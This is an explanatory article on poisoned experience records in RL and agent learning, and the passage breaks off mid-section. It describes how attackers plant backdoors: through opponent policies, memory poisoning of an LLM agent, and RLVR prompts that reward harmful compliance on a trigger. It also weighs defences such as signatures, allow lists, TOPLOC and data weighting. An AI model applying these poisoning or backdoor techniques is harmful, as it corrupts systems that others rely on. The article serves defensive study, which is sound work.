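# Defending learned policies against poisoned or low-quality experience records

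## How experience records shape a policy, and how bad ones mislead it

Many automated systems learn how to act from records of earlier attempts. A robot arm learns to fold cloth from a human operator's demonstrations, a language model learns mathematics from its own graded answers, and a software agent looks up how it handled a similar task last month. These experience records describe what a person or system observed, what it did and how that turned out. The rule learned from them, which maps situations to actions, is called a policy. In reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning that trains policies on rewards, the standard record of a single step is a transition, written (s, a, r, s′) for the state, action, reward and next state. A whole sequence of steps is a trajectory. Demonstrations often lack rewards, and a language-model agent's records may be plain text.

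A developer who trains on such records usually did not see the attempts. An issuer (a person, organisation, agent or program) vouches for each record, and a grader (a test, a program, a model or a human judge) decides whether the attempt succeeded. Either can be mistaken, and an issuer can also lie. Poisoning is deliberately adding or altering training records to change what a system learns.

### An example with ten issuers

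In an invented example, a new software release breaks a service, and an automated operator can either roll back to the previous release or patch the fault in place. Ten issuers supply 100 records of earlier incidents. Rolling back succeeded in 42 of 60 attempts (0.70), and patching succeeded in 20 of 40 (0.50). Each issuer contributed four of the patch records, two of them successes. The policy is a table of the two success rates and a rule to take the action with the higher rate, so the operator rolls back.

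If someone adds 27 false records of successful patches, patching's recorded success rate rises to 47 of 67, or 0.701, and the policy patches, even though the code, the rule and the honest records are unchanged. Adding 26 would not be enough, because the rate would be 46 of 66, or 0.697. Other attacks need fewer changes. Adding 25 false failures of rolling back would lower its rate to 42 of 85, just below patching's 0.50. Someone able to edit the log would need to relabel only nine patch failures as successes, which would raise patching's rate to 29 of 40, or 0.725. How much bad data a policy can tolerate therefore depends on what the attacker can do to the log and on how far apart the options' success rates are in the honest records.

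### What a bad record changes in each kind of learner

Few real policies are tables of two numbers. The simplest alternative is imitation. In its basic form, behavioural cloning, the training data are pairs of a situation and a demonstrated action. Each record contributes a gradient, a small push on the model's weights that makes the demonstrated action more probable in that situation. Training uses no reward, so it cannot distinguish a skilled demonstration from a clumsy or dishonest one. An imitator trained on all the incident records would favour rolling back because 60 records show it and only 40 show patching. Adding 21 patch records would make it favour patching, whatever outcomes those records claimed. Kalra et al. (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, showed that small edits to a demonstration set were enough to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour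 that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears in the input.

Offline RL learns from a fixed log without further trials, and it does use rewards. Many of its methods estimate an action value, Q(s, a), which is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted. A common update moves the estimate for each logged transition towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

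where γ is the discount factor, usually just below 1, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. A false reward shifts the estimate directly, much as the false patches did. A false next state is less conspicuous: the action then gets credit for a state to which it never led. And because the value of each state feeds into the values of the states before it, one bad transition can alter choices several steps upstream. A learner that kept acting would try the overrated action and correct the estimate when it failed. An offline learner gets no such trial.

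Language models often train on records that they have only just produced. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes a group of answers, or rollouts, to one prompt, and a grader checks each of them against an answer key or a set of tests and returns 1 or 0. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, set out how the common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), converts those grades into an advantage for each answer:

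Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. Suppose two of eight answers are correct. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the grader mistakenly accepts a third answer, that answer moves from −0.58 to +1.29, and the two correct ones drop to +1.29 as well. A single grading error therefore reverses the direction of the update for one answer and changes its size for all the others. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this error a false positive, and the rejection of a correct answer a false negative, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, that GRPO amplifies whatever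 the grader accepts, including false positives. A wrong answer key has the same effect as a grading error, and so can a prompt deliberately written to reward the wrong behaviour.

Some agents learn from stored records without any change to the model's weights. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) formally describes this cycle. Each record pairs a past query with the trace of reasoning or action that answered it. When a new query arrives, the agent retrieves the most similar records, places them in its prompt as demonstrations and produces a new trace. If the attempt counts as a success, the new pair joins the store. A bad record changes the text that the agent reads, which can strongly affect its output. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the more closely a retrieved task resembled the current one, the more closely the agent's output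 resembled the stored output, a pattern it calls experience-following. A flawed answer to a similar task therefore tends to produce another flawed answer, which may then enter the store itself.

Many agents also distil their trajectories into rules, summaries or reusable skills. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) store what happened separately from what the agent inferred from it. A faulty rule can shape a new trajectory, from which the agent may infer the same rule again, even if the first rule was not in its context at the time. They call this error reproduction. Deleting the first rule does not remove the trajectories it influenced or any later rules drawn from them. Their evidence is an association between earlier and later rules, which they describe as consistent with this mechanism, so it is still uncertain how often the mechanism operates. Such agents also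 overlap with learners that update weights. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, covers systems that keep experience as readable text and skill libraries, systems that absorb it into model parameters, and hybrids of the two.

### Honest error, poor quality and poisoning

Bad records can come from honest errors, which are false records that their issuers believe. Such errors can be very common. Zhu and Kang drew 600 training examples at random from BIRD, a widely used collection of questions paired with the database queries that answer them. One researcher proposed a correction for each faulty example, and a second verified it independently. They corrected 372 of the 600, or 62%. Across five base models, training on the original examples gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

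That result is in tension with earlier papers that found RLVR nearly immune to wrong labels. Part of the disagreement comes from the data. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the answers were right in a dataset that one of those papers had treated as entirely wrong. After they removed the right answers, a model trained on the remaining wrong ones scored 8–10% below one trained on clean data across mathematics benchmarks.

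The kind of error seems to explain the rest of the disagreement. Gupta and Joshi separate random errors, which affect right or wrong answers regardless of their other features, from systematic errors, which are tied to some property of the answer, such as its format. If a grader accepts wrong answers at rate ρ⁺ and rejects right ones at rate ρ⁻, random errors multiply the learning signal by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. Rates of 10% and 20% would leave 70% of the signal, so the model would still learn in the right direction, but more slowly. If the multiplier is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, the model learns the wrong thing. In one experiment they review, a model trained with rewards flipped on 40% of questions still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% without flips. In another, a grader wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and training reinforced the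 word because it earned the reward. That model got 0.6% of answers right, against 85.6% with accurate grading. Random errors are less harmful, but Zhu and Kang object that they are also less realistic, since most practical graders are fixed rules that err in the same way every time.

A low-quality record can be true. It may describe a clumsy success, an outdated procedure or a task that only looks like the current one. Xiong and colleagues measured what happens when an agent stores every attempt, good or bad, with no attacker involved. Their first agent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records. With a fixed memory of 100 examples, it answered 16.9% of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 13.0% when it stored every attempt and rose to 38.9% when it stored only attempts that matched the known answer. An agent that plans a car's path succeeded 40.5% of the time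 with a fixed memory, 32.5% when it stored everything and 50.9% with strict selection. A third agent, which classifies network attacks, hardly changed when it stored everything (60.3% against 60.0%) and gained about three points from strict selection.

A false record affects an update in the same way whether it is an honest mistake or a deliberate attack. But honest errors fall wherever people happen to make mistakes, and many of them partly cancel, whereas a poisoner can put every false record on the same action in the same situation. In the incident example, 27 honest mistakes spread over successes and failures of both actions would probably not change the policy's choice. A defence tested only against random noise may therefore seem far more effective than it is.

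Poisoners also differ in their goals. Some want to degrade the policy's performance in general. In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker wants a policy that earns as little cumulative reward as possible. Others plant a backdoor and want the policy to perform well until the trigger appears. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Fox in the Henhouse*, use "poisoning" only for general degradation, though the wider usage covers both. They make the distinction because general degradation often shows up at once in ordinary performance figures, while a backdoor is nearly undetectable until somebody activates it. A developer who tests a policy only on ordinary tasks could therefore catch general degradation but would have little chance of finding a backdoor.

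### What an attacker is assumed to control

Claims about attacks and defences mean little without a threat model, which states what the attacker can alter. The usual assumption, as *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) puts it, is that the attacker can influence the data stream but not the learning algorithm. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage* gives a more detailed threat model for offline RL. Anyone may share experience data, and developers train on it to save the cost of collecting their own. The attacker is a malicious data provider or processor who can alter part of the log and makes only a few small alterations to avoid detection.

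Attack papers differ in which part of the experience they let the attacker corrupt. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), which concerns RL from human feedback, lists the common choices for standard RL: the rewards, the agent's actions before they take effect, or the dynamics that determine the next state. The nine relabelled records in the incident example suggest that some powers are greater than others. An attacker who can rewrite honest records both removes evidence and adds false evidence, while one who can only add new records has to outweigh the honest ones.

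Liu and colleagues criticize work on RL backdoors for assuming that attackers have far too much access. Most earlier attacks assumed that the attacker could read and write the victim's observations or rewards during training, or construct the victim's policy outright. They argue that someone with that much access would hardly need a backdoor. The studies that follow assume much less access, which is the main reason to take their numbers seriously.

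### Three attacks through ordinary channels

In *Fox in the Henhouse*, the attacker controls only an opponent. Developers often train an RL agent against policies that others have published, and Liu and colleagues built such a policy with a hidden behavior. It occasionally makes a short sequence of legal moves that serves as a trigger. If the learning agent happens to respond with the action the attacker wants, the opponent starts to lose on purpose, and the learner collects real reward. Over many games, the learner's estimated value of that response rises, and it learns to respond that way whenever the trigger appears. The opponent never tampers with the learner's observations, rewards or weights. Every transition in the log is accurate, so a check for false records would find none.

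They tested the attack on three two-player Atari games (Pong, Boxing and Surround), with two learning algorithms and two network designs for each. The headline figure of 3% corrupted data is a setting, the probability that the opponent starts the trigger sequence during ordinary play. At that setting, the trigger produced the planted response in 31.4% to 91.3% of cases, depending on the game and the learner, so the abstract's "exceeding 90%" describes only the highest result. Networks with a longer memory were consistently more susceptible. In Boxing, the most susceptible learner's average score fell from 82.6 without the trigger to 13.1, a loss of more than 80%, when the opponent spent 30% of its steps on the trigger. When the opponent spent 5% of its steps on it, the score was still 75.1.

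Liu and colleagues report that training curves with and without the attack looked alike, and that a defender would struggle to tell them apart. But in their results for one Pong configuration, a victim trained at the 3% setting averaged 15.3 against an opponent that never used the trigger, while a victim trained without any attack averaged 18.9. A developer with a clean run for comparison might have noticed that gap. Noticing it would not have been enough to repair the policy, since in Surround, 128,000 further training steps against normal opponents lowered the trigger's success rate only from 83.2% to 69.5%.

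*MemoryGraft* describes an attack on an agent that learns by retrieval. The attacker can supply documents that the agent reads while working, such as the notes in a software repository, but cannot access the memory store directly. Srivastava and He tested the attack on the DataInterpreter agent from MetaGPT, an open framework for software agents, with GPT-4o as its model. A planted document led the agent to build a store of 110 records. Of these, 100 described sound data-analysis practice, and the other ten recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation, but were labeled as validated, safe successes. Across 12 ordinary queries, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9% of the store.

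The disproportion arises because retrieval ranks records by similarity to the query, regardless of their source. An attacker can therefore word a record like a common request and have it retrieved far more often than its share of the store would suggest. The experiment is small, and Srivastava and He acknowledge that they wrote the records by hand and that their attacker knows which files the agent will read. They also wrote the queries by hand, which may inflate the result. More importantly, the 47.9% measures what the agent retrieved, not what it then did. The experience-following that Xiong and colleagues observed makes imitation likely, but they studied other agents, without an attacker.

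The third attack works through RLVR. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who can add prompts to the training set but leaves the grader untouched. They added 200 poisoned prompts to each of three training sets, which contained 8,000 mathematics, 13,000 science and 10,000 programming problems, about 2% on average, and trained five models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. They designed the poisoned prompts so that a model earned its reward for a correct answer when it also complied with a harmful request, and lost it when it refused. The grader checked the answer as designed and returned a 1. Over the course of training, those rewards made compliance the normal response whenever the trigger was present.

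After training on the poisoned data, the trigger drew harmful responses in 60.5% to 76.3% of tests, depending on the model and the task. The same trigger drew them in 9.0% to 24.6% of tests before training, and in 10.7% to 25.8% after training on clean problems alone, so RLVR by itself does not explain the rise. Poisoning hardly changed accuracy on the legitimate tasks. One 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.0 on mathematics with the poisoned prompts in its training set and 64.7 without them. On requests without the trigger, the poisoned models were also about as safe as the cleanly trained ones. Guo and colleagues concede that the attack needs long triggers, which a filter is more likely to catch than the single words that suffice in some other backdoors.

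Guo and colleagues varied the size of the training set and found that the backdoor took hold about equally well as long as the number of poisoned prompts stayed the same. This matters for any defence that relies on honest data to outweigh the bad. In the incident example, by contrast, an attacker would need 267 false patches instead of 27 if there were ten times as many honest records in the same proportions. The difference is probably because honest records dilute false ones only where both concern the same situation, and no honest record contains the trigger. The incident table has the same weakness where it has few honest records. If no honest issuer has recorded a type of incident, a single false success determines the whole estimate for that type.

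## Accepting records only from trusted issuers

In the incident example, someone had to add 27 false patch successes to change the operator's choice. If the developers accept records only from the ten issuers they know, an outsider cannot add any of them. This works only if the developers can verify who issued each record, usually by checking a digital signature.

### From signature to log entry

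Each issuer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. To sign a record, the issuer computes the record's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the record changes, and combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that a holder of the private key signed the record, because no one else can make a valid signature.

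A signature protects only the fields it covers. If an issuer signed the situation and the action but not the outcome, anyone who handled the record later could change a recorded failure to a success. The signed content should therefore include the outcome, the issuer's identity, the date and a serial number. Formatting differences can also make a valid record fail verification, because two programs may write the same number as 1 and 1.0, which have different hashes. *AEX* (Guan, 2026), a protocol for signing the outputs of hosted language models, avoids this by converting the content to a standard form before hashing. The protocol can also record that a named field was absent from a request, so that nobody can insert it later undetected.

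The receiver first checks the record's signature, then checks that the issuer is on its allow list of trusted issuers and may vouch for this kind of record. A database team, for example, might be allowed to report database incidents but not network ones. Finally, the receiver checks that the record is fresh. Otherwise, an outsider could resubmit one genuine patch success 27 times, and every copy would have a valid signature. A receiver that remembers serial numbers will reject the copies. It can also set a maximum age, since a record from before the new software release may be genuine but out of date. When the receiver requests a record, it can send a nonce, a random number used only once, which the issuer must include in its reply. Guan notes that a nonce helps detect replays only if the receiver also keeps track of past messages or enforces a time limit.

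The receiver then writes its decision, the record's hash and the time to an append-only log. Each log entry can include the hash of the entry before it, so that a later alteration breaks the chain of hashes. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) gives another reason for keeping a log. The date in a signature comes from the signer's clock, which an attacker may have set wrongly, whereas a log preserves the order in which items arrived.

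These checks make the smallest attack in the incident example much harder. Without them, an attacker who could edit the log needed to relabel only nine failed patches. With them, the attacker would also have to re-sign the nine altered records. Each issuer recorded two failed patches, so this would take the keys of five issuers, and the log would still hold the hashes of the original records. But adding 27 new false records would take only one stolen key, because signatures don't limit how many records a key can sign.

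### Replacing and revoking keys

Issuers replace their keys periodically because a stolen key is useful only while receivers accept it. In this process, called key rotation, the issuer creates a new pair of keys and signs the new public key with the old private key. The receiver adds the new public key to its allow list and gives the old one an end date. It keeps the old public key to check records signed before the change.

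Revocation withdraws a key early. The receiver stops accepting new records signed with it and must then decide what to do about the records it has already admitted. If someone stole the key on a known date, records that entered the receiver's log before then remain credible. The receiver has to rely on the log's dates because a thief can backdate a false record but not its entry in the log. If nobody knows when the theft happened, the receiver has to assume an early date and lose some honest records. If the issuer itself was dishonest, every record it ever signed is suspect. Revocation also doesn't undo what a policy has already learned from the records.

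### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the record and that the signed content is unchanged. It does not prove that the issuer is trustworthy, since anyone can generate a key pair and sign false records with it. Certificate authorities confirm who owns a public key, but not whether the owner is honest. Guan accepts the same limit for AEX, where a signature from a malicious or wrongly trusted issuer proves only that the issuer signed the record. Putting an issuer on the allow list therefore requires a judgement about its honesty and competence that cryptography cannot provide.

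A signature does not show that the record is true, that the grader was right or that the issuer reported everything. An issuer could sign an accurate record of every successful patch and never submit the failures. Honest issuers can also sign false records without knowing it. In the Atari experiments of Liu and colleagues, the transitions that taught the backdoor were accurate, so the victim's own developers could have signed them all in good faith.

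People often trim, reformat or summarise signed records. Any such change invalidates the original signature, so whoever makes it has to sign the new version. Stokes and colleagues link each new version to the signed description of its source. Guan cautions that a chain of signed changes does not show that any particular change was correct or reasonable. The same caution applies to the signed provenance that Srivastava and He propose for agent memory, because an agent that signs its own summary of a hostile document puts a trusted signature on untrusted content.

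### From a research proposal to official advice

Stokes and colleagues at Microsoft Research developed VAMP because statistical detectors of poisoned data miss some attacks and raise false alarms about clean data. They adapted it from a system for authenticating news photographs and video. The creator of a dataset computes hashes of the data and labels and places them in a signed file called a manifest. Developers check the manifest before training, or check each batch during training. The same procedure covers the training software and the finished model.

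VAMP does less than the paper's title suggests. It detects changes that an insider or an eavesdropper makes after the creator has signed the data, but data that was already poisoned when it was signed also gets a valid manifest. Stokes and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they address one class of poisoning attack. They also assume that the certificate authorities, the ledger and all the computers running the service are secure, and they report no experiment with poisoned data.

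The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and the Australian, New Zealand and British cybersecurity agencies, recommends similar measures. It advises organisations to use authoritative sources where possible and to require signatures on both original data and any revisions. It also calls for a signed, append-only ledger of changes so that no single party can alter the data undetected. The advice on signatures explicitly covers fine-tuning and RL from human feedback, so it applies to many experience records. Before each training run, developers should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, they should abort the run and audit the whole database.

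The same guidance describes one attack that hashes can detect and one that they cannot. Some web datasets are lists of links, and an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and replace its content. The agencies say an effective attack on one such dataset could cost as little as $60. If the curator published a hash of each item, anyone downloading the data can detect the replacement. In the second attack, someone makes false edits to Wikipedia shortly before one of its snapshots, which are released at known times. The agencies cite an estimate that this could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. Hashing the snapshot would not help, because the false edits would already be in it.

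In AI 100-2 E2025, its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) lists provenance and integrity checks among the ways to reduce the risk of targeted poisoning, which it calls "notoriously challenging to defend against". For attacks that degrade general performance, it suggests removing the bad records and then protecting the dataset with these checks. That order makes sense because protecting the dataset first would preserve the poisoned records too.

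### Accepting rollouts from unknown machines

A receiver can sometimes check records itself instead of trusting their issuer. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 32 billion parameters on rollouts from machines that anyone could contribute. They used GRPO, which compares rewards within a group of answers, on 285,000 mathematics and programming tasks. The developers' own trusted machines validated the rollouts and updated the model.

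A new machine first tests its own hardware and registers a cryptographic address on a shared ledger. A central server then sends it a signed invitation. This process identifies the machine but does not assess its owner. The machine downloads the current model and checks the model's hash against one from the training servers to avoid wasting effort on a corrupted copy. It cannot choose its own prompts because a seed determines them. A formula computes the seed from the machine's address, the training step and the number of batches the machine has already submitted. A validator can repeat the calculation to detect a machine that picked easy questions.

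The machine uploads its rollouts with a commitment to the model's internal calculations. Validators check whether the right model processed the text and whether the words look like a normal sample from it. Because a machine could save money by cutting answers short, they also check that each answer either ran to the maximum length or ended with a stop token to which the model gave a probability above 0.1. If a file fails, the system rejects it and penalises and evicts the machine. Generating the commitments slowed the machines by about 1%, and in the run with shorter answers, validation typically finished within a minute.

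That speed comes partly from checking only a random subset of the submissions. Jaghouar and colleagues reason that a worker who cannot predict which batches the validators will check has an incentive to be honest in all of them. This argument is persuasive for a worker who wants to be paid, but a poisoner may be willing to lose an address to get some false records into training.

Rewards are another weak point. The contributed machines run the programming tests and report the results, and Jaghouar and colleagues describe only one check on the reported rewards, which is that they fall within set limits. A machine that claimed a 1 for a wrong answer would pass that check. The developers could catch false rewards by grading the answers again on trusted machines, but this would take extra computation. The system still depends on central servers to distribute the model and coordinate the machines.

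### How TOPLOC checks a model's calculations

The commitments come from *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, which change if the model or prompt changes. They also differ slightly when the same model and prompt run on different graphics processors, so an ordinary hash of them would not work. Ong and colleagues found that rounding errors mostly affect small activations, so TOPLOC uses only the largest.

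Every 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), the worker records the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer and their positions. It then computes a polynomial that passes through all 128 pairs of position and value. The calculation keeps only remainders after division by a whole number, which is chosen so that the 128 positions stay distinct. The polynomial's coefficients and this divisor form the commitment, which takes 258 bytes. Storing all the activations for 32 tokens would take about 262,000 bytes for the smallest model tested.

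To check the commitment, a validator runs the finished text through its own copy of the model. Jaghouar and colleagues report that this is up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because the model can process all the tokens in one pass instead of one at a time. The validator then compares its 128 largest activations with the worker's values at the same positions. Computers store each value as an exponent, which gives the scale, and a mantissa, which gives the digits. For a common 16-bit format, the validator rejects the commitment if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the mantissas of values with matching exponents have a mean difference above 10 or a median difference above 8.

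Honest runs on various processors and software produced at most 28 mismatched exponents. Altered prompts produced at least 67, and substituting another model produced at least 125. Ong and colleagues therefore report no false acceptances or rejections in the settings they tested. But they chose the thresholds after examining the errors in honest runs, so the lack of false rejections in those runs is weak evidence that honest runs on new hardware would also be accepted. The detection results are more convincing because altered prompts and substituted models produced many more mismatches than honest runs did.

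The method is also very fast. Ong and colleagues measured 0.26 milliseconds per token to make the commitment and 81 milliseconds to validate it. They estimate that zkLLM, a system that produces a full mathematical proof of the calculation, would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer.

TOPLOC may miss small changes, such as a minor edit to the prompt or light extra training of the model. It also cannot detect a worker who generates text with a smaller model and then runs it through the correct one to obtain the activations. The same trick should work with human-written text. A valid commitment therefore shows that the correct model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. INTELLECT-2's check on word choice partly covers this gap. Validators look for many tokens to which the large model assigns a low probability, a pattern found in text from smaller models. A few planted words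 in an otherwise normal answer might not change the pattern enough for validators to notice.

### Correct answers with unwanted content

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies what happens when participants plant such words. In its version of decentralised GRPO, several participants share answers, and each participant grades them and trains its own model, so none can lie about rewards. But the grader checks only the format and the final answer, or runs tests on code, and GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a correct solution contains an unwanted sentence, training reinforces that sentence too.

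In the main experiments, one of four participants was malicious, and the models had 1.5 billion parameters. The attacker's harmless marker phrase appeared in almost 100% of the honest models' answers within 40 training iterations. A false equation reached about 90%, and an instruction to load an attacker's code library exceeded 50%. Another attack made the honest models' answers more than twice as long as normal. Withholding the answer key did not help, because the attacker could generate several solutions and use the most common answer.

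The attacker's power depended on who assigned the questions. When all participants answered the same questions, attacks failed if the malicious share was very small. When participants chose their own questions, reducing the malicious share made little difference to the false-equation attack, because the attacker supplied every answer to the questions it chose. INTELLECT-2's seed formula would prevent participants from choosing their questions.

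Blagoev and colleagues tried two defences. The first requires every token to be among the 50 most probable at that point under the shared model. It stopped the marker phrase and the code library but not the false equation, because the wrong digit was among those 50. This defence also requires all participants to have the same model. The second uses another language model as a judge and sets the reward to zero for any answer the judge classifies as malicious. It stopped the phrase and the library completely. The false equation spread until about iteration 50, after which the honest models unlearned it.

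Neither defence stopped the long answers. The attacker had sampled 80 answers per question from the model being trained and submitted the longest correct one, so the text was the model's own and the mathematics was right. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit for each type of task.

The judge's reliability varied with its size and with whether its prompt asked it to reason before deciding:

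| Judge model | False equations accepted | Planted phrases accepted | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, with reasoning | 1.54% | 3.75% | 74.75% |
| 14 billion parameters, without reasoning | 19.44% | 86% | 95% |
| 7 billion parameters, with reasoning | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 32 billion parameters, with reasoning | 1.23% | 37% | 96% |

The judge that caught the most planted phrases also rejected a quarter of the good solutions. The largest judge often did not mention the planted phrase, perhaps because it focused on the mathematics. These rates come from only 100 malicious answers of each kind, which the judges assessed four times. Blagoev and colleagues also did not test attackers who adapt to the defences, for example by including text designed to manipulate the judge.

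They propose a stricter check that they did not build. If all participants had the same model, used exactly reproducible calculations and published their random seeds, anyone could regenerate an answer and reject it if any token differed. This would exclude inserted text. It would exclude the long answers too only if someone other than the worker chose the seeds, because otherwise an attacker could keep trying seeds until one gave a long answer.

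### What an allow list costs

A receiver can check a language-model rollout by repeating the calculation, because it has the model and the prompt. It can't rerun a past service failure or a robot's session of folding cloth, so for records like these it has to rely much more on the issuer, and an allow list of trusted issuers is hard to avoid.

The most obvious drawback of a strict allow list is that it excludes useful newcomers. In INTELLECT-2, generating the rollouts took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them, and a strict allow list would have turned away the strangers who supplied that computation. Newcomers may also have seen kinds of incidents that no listed issuer has, which makes their records of those incidents especially valuable but also especially dangerous if false. A receiver can store such records and wait for other evidence before training on them, but it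 goes without their benefit in the meantime.

Allow lists also work badly when there are very many sources. The NSA guidance recommends authoritative sources in general, but for web-crawled data it calls decisions about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient". It suggests relying on agreement between many websites instead.

An allow list also concentrates risk. An attacker can steal one issuer's key instead of defeating every later defence, and can do more damage with it the more developers trust listed issuers. An attacker who steals the key that controls the list can do even more damage by adding issuers or widening an existing issuer's permissions. Developers can reduce the risk by requiring two people to approve changes to the list and by keeping each issuer's permissions narrow. With narrow permissions, an attacker who stole the database key in the incident example could not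 use it to report network failures, but could still sign any number of false database records.

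## Screening and weighting records by quality

To catch false records that carry a valid signature, a developer has to examine their content. Some methods reject suspicious records, while others keep them but give them less weight in training. All these methods also penalise some good records, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, the share of good records that a method flags.

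### Impossible, unusual and unsuccessful records

The easiest screen is a validity check, which rejects records that cannot be true. In the incident example, a record is invalid if it names an action other than rolling back or patching, or if the incident ended before it began. In a log of transitions, each next state should match the state at the start of the following step. Such checks rarely reject a good record, but they catch only careless errors, so a record that falsely reports a successful patch will pass if its dates are plausible.

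Outlier tests reject records that differ too much from the rest. For text, a common measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the words a low probability. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested a standard perplexity filter on the memories of agents built on ten language models. The filter reduced the share of tests in which poisoned memories produced the attacker's intended behaviour only from 62.6% to 58.6%, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks from 94.4% to 61.3%. A version adapted to these memories reduced the share to 30.5% with 93.2% accuracy, so the filter's performance depends heavily on calibration.

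Calibration cannot remove the underlying problem that unusual records are often true, and false records often look normal. An honest report of a new kind of failure is unusual and especially useful, while each of the 27 false patch successes could look just like one of the 20 real ones.

Developers also filter by outcome, keeping only successful trajectories or those with the highest return (total reward). This suits a policy that learns by imitation, and it helped the agents that Xiong and colleagues studied, but their filter could check outcomes against a known answer. If the attacker has falsified the outcomes, a success filter helps the attack. In the incident example, it would keep all 27 false patches and delete 38 honest failures. It also doesn't help with records that are true but misleading, such as the games that the opponent in *Fox in the Henhouse* lost on purpose.

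### Why failed attempts are worth keeping

Even with no attacker, keeping only successful records would make the incident table useless for comparing actions. It would leave 42 successful rollbacks and 20 successful patches, so both actions would have a success rate of 100%. Without the failures, the table would no longer show that rolling back works better. GRPO also needs rewards that differ. If all eight answers to a prompt are correct, every reward equals the group's mean, and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

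An agent that reads its records can learn from a failure more directly. *ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses ReasoningBank, an open-source tool, to write an agent's lessons from both successful and failed runs. These lessons can be strategies drawn from successes or warnings drawn from failures. Failed runs have to stay labeled as failures, because an imitator trained on them, or an agent that retrieves them as examples to follow, would repeat the mistakes. Developers can therefore leave failed runs out of the demonstrations and still use them to estimate values or write warnings.

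### Weighting by similarity to a trusted set

Suppose a developer has a few trajectories that someone has carefully verified, and a much larger log of unknown quality. Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, use the verified trajectories to decide how much to trust each of the others. They train a discriminator, a model that estimates the probability d that a trajectory came from the verified set and not from the main log. During training, it sees equal numbers from both. Each trajectory τ in the log then gets a weight:

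w(τ) = d(τ) / (1 − d(τ)), limited to between 0.001 and 2

A trajectory with d = 0.5 gets a weight of 1, one with d = 0.6 gets 1.5, and one with d = 0.1 gets 0.11. Behavioural cloning then multiplies each trajectory's training loss by its weight and is otherwise unchanged. The verified set determines the weights but is not used to train the policy.

With a perfect discriminator, the ratio would equal a trajectory's probability in clean data divided by its probability in the log. Weighting by this ratio makes the log equivalent, on average, to clean data. If a fraction ε of the log is corrupt, the ratio cannot exceed 1 / (1 − ε), which is 1.25 at 20% contamination, 2 at 50% and 5 at 80%. Pandian and Baheri prove an error bound that does not depend on the contamination rate, but only if the upper limit on the weights is at least 1 / (1 − ε). Their limit of 2 meets this condition only up to 50%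 contamination.

The tests used four simulated robots that learn to move, and corrupted between 20% and 100% of the trajectories by inverting rewards, adding noise to states or actions, or shuffling next states. The weighted policy kept more than 80% of its clean performance at up to 60% contamination, while ordinary cloning kept about half at the 60% level. However, when only a few trajectories had noisy states, the weighted policy did 3–7% worse than the best alternative on two of the robots.

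The results at 100% contamination are harder to accept. With noise in every trajectory's actions, one weighted policy still scored above 10,000, against about 2,500 for ordinary cloning. The theory gives no reason to expect this, because the proof assumes that the log has some clean trajectories, and here there are none for the weights to favour.

The corruption in these tests was also mostly random noise. A poisoner could copy an expert's trajectory and change only the steps after a trigger, so the trajectory as a whole might still look clean. In *dataRLsec*, Pandian and Kshetri (2026) propose protecting the verified set with a hash. They concede that the method may struggle with finely crafted attacks and that it needs a reliable and representative verified set. If the verified incidents include no network failures, for example, the discriminator may treat every honest record of one as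 contamination.

### Estimating a record's influence on the policy

Similarity to good data is only an indirect sign of what a record does to a policy. A developer could measure the effect directly by deleting the record, retraining and comparing the two policies, but doing this for 1,000 records would take 1,000 training runs. Influence functions approximate the answer from a single trained policy. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, apply them to robot demonstrations. The influence of a demonstration ξ is

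Ψ(ξ) = −∇J(π)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(ξ)

The terms have the following meanings:

- ∇ℓ(ξ) is the gradient of the training loss on the demonstration, which gives the direction in the model's weights that would make the policy fit it worse. The minus sign reverses this direction, because training reduces the loss.
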